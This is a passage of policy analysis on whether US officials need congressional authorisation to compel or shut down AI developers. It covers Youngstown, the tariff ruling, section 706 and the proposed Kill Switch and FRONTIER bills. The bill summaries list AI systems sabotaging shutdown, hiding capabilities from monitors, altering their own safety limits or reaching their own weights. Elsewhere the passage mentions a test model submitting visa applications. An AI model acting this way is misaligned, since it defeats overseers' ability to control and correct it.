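American constitutional law already requires a statute for most coercion of domestic companies. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

The United States was fighting in Korea when the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defence, because almost all weapons needed steel. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on to manage the mills for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

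The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, while passing the Taft–Hartley labour law, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants in such emergencies. Black also wrote that the president could not, as commander in chief, take private property to stop labour disputes from halting production, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

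Truman could instead have used Taft–Hartley to order the workers back for eighty days, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Defense Production Act of the time also contained a procedure for seizing property, but the government's lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The case therefore did not test how judges would rule if a president faced a real emergency and Congress had provided no way to meet it.

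### Where an AI order would fall

Five of the six justices in the majority wrote concurring opinions, according to Annenberg Classroom, and later judges have relied most on Jackson's. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, because the president then adds Congress's powers to his own. If Congress has been silent, he must rely on his own powers in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category, since Congress had passed laws on when the government could take over private property and Truman had used none of them.

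A shutdown order would be most secure legally if a statute such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act clearly authorised it. Congress has neither granted nor refused a general power to halt AI systems, so an order without a statute behind it would probably fall in Jackson's twilight zone. Judges might uphold such an order against a model that was already doing damage. But the president would still need some constitutional power of his own, and Jackson allowed the commander in chief much less latitude at home than abroad. Black's majority opinion has no twilight zone, and the order would fail under his reasoning.

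If Congress voted the Kill Switch bill down, companies could compare that vote with the one in 1947, when Congress rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes. A president who later ordered a shutdown on his own authority would be in a position closer to Truman's when he seized the steel mills in 1952. A bill that dies in committee is weaker evidence of what Congress wants.

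Compelled retraining is harder to classify. In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) distinguish an order to remove a model's built-in safety controls from an order to supply the model, partly because the altered model's behaviour would be harder to predict. The three lawyers think an order to remove the controls would raise questions under *Youngstown*, which Anthropic also cited in its lawsuit.

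If the Defense Production Act covers retraining, the president would have Congress's authorisation. Otherwise, he would be relying on his own powers in an area where Congress has set out how the government may obtain what it needs for defence. A judge could reasonably compare that with Truman's decision to bypass the same act. Another judge might reply that Congress in 1950 had no view on retraining AI models, which would leave the order in the twilight zone.

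Jackson also considered how other countries had handled emergencies. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement. Governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend all of those rights and nobody restored them. In France, only parliament could grant emergency powers. In Britain, Parliament delegated sweeping powers to ministers during both world wars, but it supervised the ministers and could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are consistent with free government only when somebody other than the executive controls them.

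But he thought a statute passed in advance was enough. He noted with approval the 99 statutory grants of emergency or wartime power that the attorney general had listed in 1939, because people could learn from such statutes what the government might do to them. *Youngstown* is therefore good authority for requiring a statute, but not for requiring a vote on every measure.

### Major questions and the tariff ruling

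Officials who coerce an AI developer will usually cite some statute, as they did both times in 2026. *Youngstown* is then less useful to the company, because the dispute becomes about how far the statute reaches, as it did before Judge Lin. The major questions doctrine may help the company, since it requires Congress to grant sweeping powers in clear words.

In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not allow the government to cancel $430 billion of debt. In 2022 it refused to read a workplace safety statute as permitting a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans.

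The doctrine came up again a week before Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The act allows him to "regulate" imports after he declares an emergency over a threat mainly from abroad. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to tax imports from every trading partner.

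Of the six justices in the majority, only Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough. The ruling on tariffs is binding, but what Roberts wrote about the doctrine did not have majority support.

Roberts rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt. He pointed out that the president could gain the power he claimed just by declaring an emergency, and that the government thought no court could review that declaration. Congress could then stop him only with a veto-proof majority. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago. This is one of the better arguments for specific approval, because it suggests that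 Congress finds it hard to take back a power it has delegated.

In a dissent that Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, Brett Kavanaugh objected that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a statute on foreign affairs. In his view, Congress has deliberately given presidents wide discretion in that field since the founding.

An AI developer would probably get less help from the ruling than the importers did. IEEPA also lets the president "compel" and "prohibit" transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest, and the majority thought tariffs were different in kind from those powers. A ban on foreign customers' access to a model would fit the act's wording better than a tariff did. The Constitution also gives Congress alone the power over tariffs, while presidents have some independent authority over foreign affairs. Roberts left open how judges should treat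 other powers that affect foreign affairs.

He also gave weight to novelty and size. The developer would have a good argument on novelty, since the June order was hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's past opinions on remote access to software. Its argument on size would be weaker, because withdrawing two models for 18 days is tiny compared with tariffs that the government had claimed would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. A licence requirement for every frontier model, or a national limit on training compute, might be large enough for the doctrine to apply. The doctrine is therefore more likely to stop a broad new system of control than a single order, even one that does great harm to one company.

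### Rules for military AI

A court can rule that officials need a statute, but somebody still has to decide what should be in it. On the day of the tariff ruling, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that a defence secretary and a company's chief executive should not settle these rules in private. He thought that a company could refuse the military's business and the military could go elsewhere, but that the public would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then decide which missions the jet could fly.

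Rozenshtein asked people who sympathised with Anthropic to imagine a different administration in 2029, which might want to stop using xAI's models if the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He also pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions could not constrain the government for long, because the Pentagon could buy a model without them from another supplier. Only legislation would still apply after a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what officials must disclose about their use.

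Castro (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute with some corporate funding. He saw the dispute as an ordinary disagreement over a purchase that became troubling once officials threatened to use emergency powers to impose terms the company had rejected. He warned that some companies might leave the federal market and others might weaken their safeguards to stay in it. He wanted Congress to write the boundaries into law and the Pentagon to add detailed doctrine on human control and auditing.

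Both men were asking for general rules that would still leave individual decisions to the executive. Their argument is convincing for compulsion, where the main questions about surveillance and weapons were known long before the ultimatum. It is less useful for restraint, because a rule about what the military may buy does not determine when officials may shut down a product.

### O'Keefe's proposal for approving government AI

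O'Keefe (2026) proposes a more demanding scheme in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. It covers the government's own use of AI and would not require approval for orders to developers. Its premise is that soldiers and civil servants can refuse to take part in abuses, while AI systems might obey any instruction. O'Keefe argues that if a few such systems could do the work of whole departments, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate has to confirm.

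Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The law would ban AI from these uses by default. Officials who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would companies that wilfully helped them. Congress would pre-approve the use of low-risk systems, such as narrow AI tools, and the development and testing of new systems.

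For anything else, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, test results, users and permitted uses. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would then pass an ordinary law allowing that deployment. The law could include an expiry date and specify which later changes needed new approval. O'Keefe also calls for a Congressional AI Research Office to help members judge the proposals. It would have technical experts, separate staff for the majority and minority parties, and secure computers for examining classified systems.

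Some of this would affect compulsion indirectly. If officials ordered a developer to supply a model for unapproved domestic surveillance, the developer could answer that complying would be a crime. But O'Keefe's list does not include foreign battlefields, so it would probably have supported only one of Anthropic's two restrictions. Officials could still demand a prototype, because development and testing would have advance approval.

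Congress could extend the scheme to compulsion directly. Officials who want a developer to retrain a model usually know what they want and why, and they could put that into a proposal. O'Keefe favours individual votes because he thinks legislators can assess a particular system more easily than they can write rules for every future one, and that reasoning applies here too. The Kill Switch bill illustrates the difficulty of writing such rules, since its definitions might well have excluded the incident that prompted it.

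The scheme is poorly suited to restraining developers because nothing is authorised until Congress acts. If Congress does not approve a new government system, officials can carry on with human staff. But if it had to approve each shutdown order and did nothing, a dangerous model would keep running. The research office would be useful in either case. When the government and Anthropic disagreed in June about how serious a jailbreak was, Congress had no dedicated body of its own to examine the evidence.

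A vote on a single company also carries a legal risk. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. Lee and colleagues report that Anthropic objected to the president's directive against it on this ground, but the prohibition applies more naturally to an act of Congress. Legislators approving an order against a named developer would need to show that they were addressing a danger, not punishing the company.

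### Germany's rule for armed deployments

Germany already applies the stronger version of legislative approval to its armed forces. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government generally needs the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, before it deploys them. The Parliamentary Participation Act (*Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, 2005) regulates the procedure, and its Section 1 requires the Bundestag's consent for deployments of armed German forces abroad. In imminent danger the government may act first, but it must then seek consent without delay and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses.

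The German rule shows that a country can normally require prior consent and still let its government respond to an emergency, though the rule concerns soldiers and so is not a precedent for orders to companies. A similar law for AI might require a vote before officials could compel a developer to supply or retrain a model, but let them restrain a dangerous model first and seek approval afterwards.

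The United States could not expect the same results from copying Germany's requirement for parliamentary consent. A German chancellor normally has a majority in the Bundestag and can usually count on its consent. This makes the check weaker than it looks on paper, but also makes deadlock less likely. An American president may face a Congress that the other party controls.

### The objection from gridlock

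Critics of prior approval doubt that Congress could do the job. O'Keefe accepts that it is unpopular, polarised and often gridlocked, and that an approval requirement might prevent the government from doing useful things. He replies that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of soldiers and their daily rations, and that members are still closely involved in major defence purchases. This is only partly reassuring, because AI is harder than rations for members to understand without expert staff. O'Keefe also doubts that the new research office would be enough to end what he calls Congress's "current slumber".

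Gorsuch gave a different reply to the objection from delay in his concurrence in the tariff case. He accepted that legislation is slow and that presidents are tempted to bypass it, but he thought deliberation was the purpose of the process. Laws that need broad support also tend to last, so people can plan around them. That matters to an AI company deciding which safeguards to train into a model it hopes to sell to the military. Delay is a more serious objection for officials who think they must stop a model this week.

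Legislative gridlock would persist without an approval requirement, but it would then favour the president, as it does with IEEPA emergencies. Under a prior-approval rule, it favours inaction. Inaction is often tolerable when the government wants to compel a company to supply a model, since it can usually buy one from another company or keep negotiating, but it could be disastrous when the government wants to restrain a developer.

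Kavanaugh thought Congress already had enough control, because either chamber can insist on conditions before it agrees to fund the government. Funding gives Congress real influence over wars and weapons programmes, which need a lot of money over a long time, but much less over a letter telling a company to disable a model, which costs officials almost nothing to send.

In the steel case Jackson conceded that no court could keep power in Congress's hands if Congress failed to deal with problems wisely and in time. Judges who strike down an order because no statute authorises it cannot make Congress pass one. A president who faces a crisis before Congress has legislated will be under great pressure to act anyway.

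## The case for executive action under existing powers

Some officials and lawyers think the executive should be free to coerce AI developers without new authorisation from Congress. Most of them accept that an order needs a legal basis, and they find one in existing statutes and the president's constitutional powers. They doubt that another vote would improve the decision, because officials know more than legislators, can act faster and have to answer to voters afterwards.

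People can hold this view without wanting the government to coerce developers often. The Trump administration holds a version of it while opposing most AI regulation, and wants discretion over whether to act at all.

### Speed, secrecy and intelligence

Alexander Hamilton, Madison's opponent in the 1793 debate, had made the classic argument for a strong executive five years earlier, in *Federalist* No. 70. He wrote that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group, and that a country needs these qualities to resist foreign attack and enforce its laws. He also thought one person was easier to hold responsible, because the members of a council can blame each other.

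In an AI emergency, officials may have to act before a dangerous model spreads. If they had to explain a jailbreak to several hundred legislators first, the details could leak to people who wanted to use it. Officials also have information from intelligence agencies and AI companies that Congress lacks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department runs a voluntary review process that has covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

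However, Hamilton was arguing for one president instead of a committee, not for a president who could do without the legislature. In the same essay he wrote that quick decisions in a legislature do more harm than good, because disagreement encourages deliberation. His argument is a good reason to let one official carry out a shutdown, but it does not determine who should decide which models officials may shut down.

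Congress can also play some part in a secret measure. Presidents have to notify the intelligence committees of covert action, though in exceptional cases they can limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress. Those members do not have to approve the operation, but the practice suggests that a small group of legislators could consider a secret measure without a public debate.

The executive may also be less united than Hamilton hoped. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight of AI, while David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that new rules would slow development and reduce competition.

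### Elections and public opinion

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, gave a fuller modern defence of executive power in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argue that modern government is too large and complex for Congress to supervise, so Congress delegates broad powers, especially in a crisis. After the September 2001 attacks and during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the president sweeping new authority within weeks. Judges tend to defer until an emergency has passed. Posner and Vermeule also argue that statutes such as the War Powers Resolution have done little to restrain presidents.

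Posner and Vermeule think politics restrains presidents better than statutes do. A president needs public support, but voters cannot easily tell whether a president who claims emergency powers is acting honestly. An honest president therefore has a reason to provide evidence of good faith, for instance by appointing people from the other party or letting an independent commission investigate. Strict statutes might prevent abuses, but they would also stop a trustworthy president from doing something useful.

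A president who wanted to withdraw an AI model could follow this advice by publishing an outside assessment of the danger. The Commerce Department published no such assessment in June 2026, yet it lifted its order without a court ruling. That is some evidence that politics can restrain officials, but Anthropic's promises explain the reversal at least as well as public pressure does.

Political restraint conflicts with the argument for secrecy, because voters cannot punish a president for sabotage they never hear about. They may also approve when a president coerces an unpopular company, and a president in a second term cannot run again. Congressional elections could still provide some restraint. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the Democratic majorities elected in November would investigate the AI companies' conduct over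 the previous two years. Those investigations might reveal what officials had demanded of the companies, though months later.

Richard Pildes, a law professor at New York University, made a different objection in *Law and the President*, his 2012 review of the book. He argued that law and politics are hard to separate, because a president who appears to break the law often loses support for that reason. If he is right, a clear statute on AI orders could strengthen political restraint even if no court enforced it.

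### Approval that Congress has already given

Defenders of executive action also argue that Congress approved many coercive measures when it passed statutes granting broad powers. In their view, a president who uses those powers is carrying out Congress's wishes, and legislators who object can amend the law.

The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). President Carter had agreed to end lawsuits by Americans against the Iranian government and send their claims to an international tribunal in order to free American hostages in Iran. President Reagan put the agreement into effect. The Court found direct statutory authority for only part of what the two presidents had done. It upheld the suspension of the lawsuits anyway, because related statutes gave presidents wide discretion and Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Justice William Rehnquist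 wrote that Congress cannot anticipate every action a president may need to take.

He also stressed that the decision was narrow. A president who shut down an AI model could cite related statutes on exports, emergencies and defence production, but Congress has no comparable history of accepting such orders.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

The closest thing to a standing power to close a data centre is probably section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606). It lets the president close communications facilities or place them under government control, so it permits both restraint and compulsion. The triggers differ for radio and wire:

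| | Radio stations | Wire facilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
| What the president may do | Suspend rules, close stations, remove equipment, or let a department use or control them | The same |
| When the power ends | When the president chooses | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress passes a concurrent resolution |

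In both cases the president must also consider the measure necessary for national security or defence. The government must pay owners just compensation if it takes over their facilities. Congress does not have to approve the proclamation or the order. Its power to end wire measures by concurrent resolution is legally doubtful, for the same reason as the similar clause in the War Powers Resolution.

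The US government had used such powers before section 706 existed. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Wilson had the Navy take over or close radio stations. In July 1918 Congress authorised him to take control of the telephone and telegraph systems, and the Post Office ran them for a year. Congress added the wire power to section 706 in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. During the Second World War the government took amateur radio operators off the air and gave military messages priority, but it left the national telephone network in private hands. In 1951 Congress extended the radio power to other transmitting devices that enemy bombers might use to navigate.

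Nobody knows how far the wire power extends to the internet. In 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a cybersecurity bill that critics called an internet "kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president broader powers than their bill would. Congress did not pass the bill.

A president could use the radio power by proclaiming a national emergency over a dangerous model, but closing a data centre's wireless equipment would not stop its computers. Stopping them would require the wire power, which the president could use only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A hostile government's use of AI to attack American power stations might qualify as one, but an American company's model that escaped during testing probably would not, however much damage it did.

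Whether section 706 covers a data centre then depends on the definition of wire communication. The Communications Act defines it as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, including facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". The routers and cables that connect a data centre to the internet fit this definition well. The chips that run a model are harder to include, because they produce answers rather than transmit them. Similarly, a bank sends and receives many messages by wire, but few people would call the whole bank a wire communication facility.

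Training fits the definition even less well. Chips in a training cluster exchange huge amounts of data by cable, and the government could argue that this exchange is wire communication. But the D.C. Circuit read the same definition narrowly in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), holding that the Federal Communications Commission could not regulate what a television receiver did with a broadcast after the transmission had ended. A company could argue that calculations inside a data centre are similarly separate from the transmission of messages to and from it.

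A president with a valid proclamation could probably cut a data centre's outside connections, which would stop customers from using a model and might contain one that was attacking other computers. The company could still continue training inside the building, however. An order to close the whole building would be much easier to challenge, especially under the major questions doctrine.

### *Curtiss-Wright* and foreign affairs

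If no statute authorises the action, the president's lawyers may turn to *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). In 1934, Congress let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He imposed one the same day. Prosecutors later charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had delegated too much power to the president.

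The Supreme Court upheld the delegation by seven votes to one. Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress could give the president more discretion abroad than at home, partly because the president had confidential sources of information. He also called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations, with a power that did not depend on an act of Congress. Presidents' lawyers have quoted that passage ever since.

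The passage was unnecessary to the decision, because Congress had authorised the arms ban. Sutherland took the phrase from a speech John Marshall made in 1800 as a member of Congress. Marshall was defending President Adams for carrying out a treaty, and did not claim that a president can ignore the legislature.

Later opinions have limited *Curtiss-Wright*. In a footnote to his *Youngstown* opinion, Jackson wrote that the case at most suggested that a president might act abroad without Congress, not that he might act against its wishes. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the president alone decides whether to recognise a foreign government, but it rejected a broader claim, based on Sutherland's language, to presidential control of foreign policy.

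*Curtiss-Wright* is still useful to the government in defending AI export restrictions made under a statute, since the case was about an export ban. It supports a broad reading of what Congress may delegate. It gives much less support to an order that no statute covers, or to one that mainly affects a model's use inside the United States.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary commitments since the summer. On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent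 auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole system.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. That suggests companies could refuse, so the accord is not in itself coercion. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI had both seen in June what officials could do without a new law.

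The administration argues that legislators cannot write good rules for a technology that changes so quickly. Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who heads the federal personnel office, told Curi that the worst approach would be to regulate as if knowledge were "static". He and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can be as effective as government oversight, because directors who receive them have serious obligations under securities law.

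Kupor has also kept open the possibility of enforcement, pointing in an October interview to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. He also wanted the government to be able to verify companies' claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, which is also the source for his comments on existing laws. But he opposed a general slowdown because foreign competitors would carry on. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, defends the administration's reliance on existing laws and agencies, arguing that they can deal with actual harms without a new bureaucracy for hypothetical ones. It also argues that large AI companies may want regulation because they expect to control the regulators.

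### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. They report to Trump and Wiles.

The Super Intelligence Force has to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. According to Townhall, it will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and how the government could respond better, including under its existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter includes considering whether the law should require AI companies to report such incidents. It also quotes Representative Lori Trahan,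 a Democrat, objecting that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started its 120-day working period, which would end on 12 February 2027. Members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of and accountability for AI models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account of the meeting.

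That week the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents. The warning sounds like an order, although the Force was still considering whether the law should require reporting.

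Other agencies have started to organise enforcement. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October set up a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to liaise with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department announced the task force on 5 November.

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the companies that had signed the accord and agreed deadlines with them. The companies are to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These dates make the commitments easier to check, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

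### Powers granted for another purpose

The claim that Congress has already approved an action is weakest when officials use a power for a purpose Congress did not have in mind. In 2008, Congress set aside $700 billion to buy troubled assets from financial institutions. That December, after a separate rescue for carmakers failed in the Senate, President Bush used some of the money to lend to General Motors and Chrysler. The loans may have been good policy, but after the Senate result it is hard to say Congress had approved them.

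The June directive raises a similar difficulty. SOFX's *Fable 5 jailbreak dispute triggers first U.S. export ban* describes it as the first known use of American export-control law against a commercial AI model already in service, whereas earlier controls had targeted chips. Congress granted this power to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, but officials also used the order to obtain promises about a company's future releases.

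Defenders can reply that Congress uses general words because it cannot foresee new technology. This is a good answer when the technology has changed but the purpose of using the power has not. If an enemy were using an American data centre to direct attacks, cutting its cables would serve much the same purpose as closing a telegraph office in 1942. But the reply would be weak if a president proclaimed a threat of war to punish a company or win a contract dispute, because the purpose would have changed too.

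Courts cannot always stop such a change of purpose. When the government took over the telephone system in 1918, critics argued that the war did not require it. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument because it concerned whether the president had abused his power, not whether he had it. The Court repeated this reasoning in *Dalton v. Specter*, the 1994 case Judge Lin relied on.

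A company has a better chance of defeating an order in court when the statute gives the power to a department. Judges can then review whether officials followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, as Lin did with Hegseth's designation. They cannot review the president's own decisions on those grounds, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to him. Section 706 gives its powers to the president, so a company challenging an order under it would have to show that the order fell outside the statute or violated the Constitution.

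Kupor's warning about static rules also applies to old statutes. If a law passed in 2026 would soon be obsolete, a power Congress wrote for telegraph offices in 1942 is unlikely to suit AI data centres. The Force could partly address this by publishing a list of the powers officials expect to use against AI developers, and for what purposes. Legislators could then object before an emergency. If they knew about a proposed use and did not object, that would be better evidence of consent than their predecessors' vote to grant the power for another purpose.

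## The case for emergency orders that lapse unless confirmed

Several countries handle other kinds of emergency with a compromise between prior approval and executive discretion. The legislature delegates power in advance, with set triggers and limits, and an official's measure lapses unless someone else confirms it.

People who favour this arrangement for AI accept that a vote may come too late to stop a dangerous model. They also share Chief Justice Roberts's worry that Congress finds it hard to take back delegated power, because the president can veto the attempt. If an emergency order lapses automatically, the president needs Congress to pass something to keep it in force. Senator Mike Lee proposed this rule for all national emergencies in 2019, with a 30-day limit, but Congress did not pass his bill.

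### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, designed the best-known scheme of this kind in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism. He expected that after any major attack a president would demand extra powers and a frightened public would support him. Ackerman was willing to grant those powers, including the power to detain suspects, but wanted them to become harder to keep over time.

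The president, acting alone, could declare an emergency for about a week, long enough for Congress to meet. A simple majority could then extend it for two or three months. Another two months would require 60% of the vote, the next two 70%, and any further extension 80%. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A declaration lasts 21 days, the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly, and later extensions need 60%.

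As the threshold rises, a smaller minority can end the emergency, so the president has to keep persuading his opponents. They need information to judge his case, and Ackerman would have given opposition parties most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency. He also wanted the government to compensate people it had detained by mistake. Neither of the two main AI shutdown bills now before Congress would compensate a company for a mistaken order.

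Under Ackerman's timetable, the Commerce Department's order of 12 June against Anthropic would have needed a vote around 19 June, eleven days before officials withdrew it. The outcome of such votes would depend heavily on party numbers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and hold the Senate by 56 to 44. From January, President Trump would therefore need Democratic votes even for a first extension. Once extensions require 80% support, 21 senators could end an order by voting against extending it.

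Letting an order lapse is a weakness when the danger does not fade. After a terrorist attack, the police can usually regain control within months. A model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to do so six months later, and if the order lapses, its developer can put it back on sale. But by then Congress would have had at least six months to pass an ordinary law on such models by simple majority.

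Ackerman's scheme also works best for measures the government can undo. Confirmation afterwards is a much better safeguard for orders that restrain a developer than for orders that compel one to act, because officials could keep a copy of a model's weights even after the legislature voted against confirming the order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sets triggers and limits for emergency orders but does not require that they be confirmed. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

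The Homeland Security secretary would have to update these coverage tests by rule within 90 days and then every year. The secretary, who also issues the orders, could therefore change which companies have to obey them.

Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary would have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
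- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

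The bill's exclusion for structured testing applies to all four, and it includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Under H.R. 9917, the secretary could sometimes issue an order before anyone was hurt, for example if a system had hidden a capability. But a credible warning that an incident was coming would not justify an order. For warnings, the secretary would have to consider rules under which companies respond in steps, which could include moving customers to an earlier version of a model, and whether those steps might disrupt critical infrastructure.

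A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. It could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days. The secretary would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it up to $20 million a day for disobedience.

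H.R. 9917 sets no end date for an order and does not require the secretary to lift one when the danger passes. Congress would receive a report on the incident, the company and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not provide for a vote. A company could go out of business long before anyone outside the executive branch, except a judge, had to decide whether the order was still necessary.

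Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House and Lieu will chair their caucus.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the Kill Switch bill. Most of the act concerns safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, but Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

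The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ training operations. Section 8 has no revenue test, so it could apply to a start-up or to a model that a company uses only internally.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to be helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending, so officials could act on a prediction, which H.R. 9917 does not allow.

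An order under section 8 would go through up to four stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The company can request a hearing within 10 days. The secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order and must decide within 30 days. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
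3. If the secretary wants to continue, he must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lapses after 90 days.
4. He can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as he likes, but he needs a new finding based on current facts each time.

The secretary would also have to lift an order early if the company met the order's conditions or the risk was no longer imminent. Violations would bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

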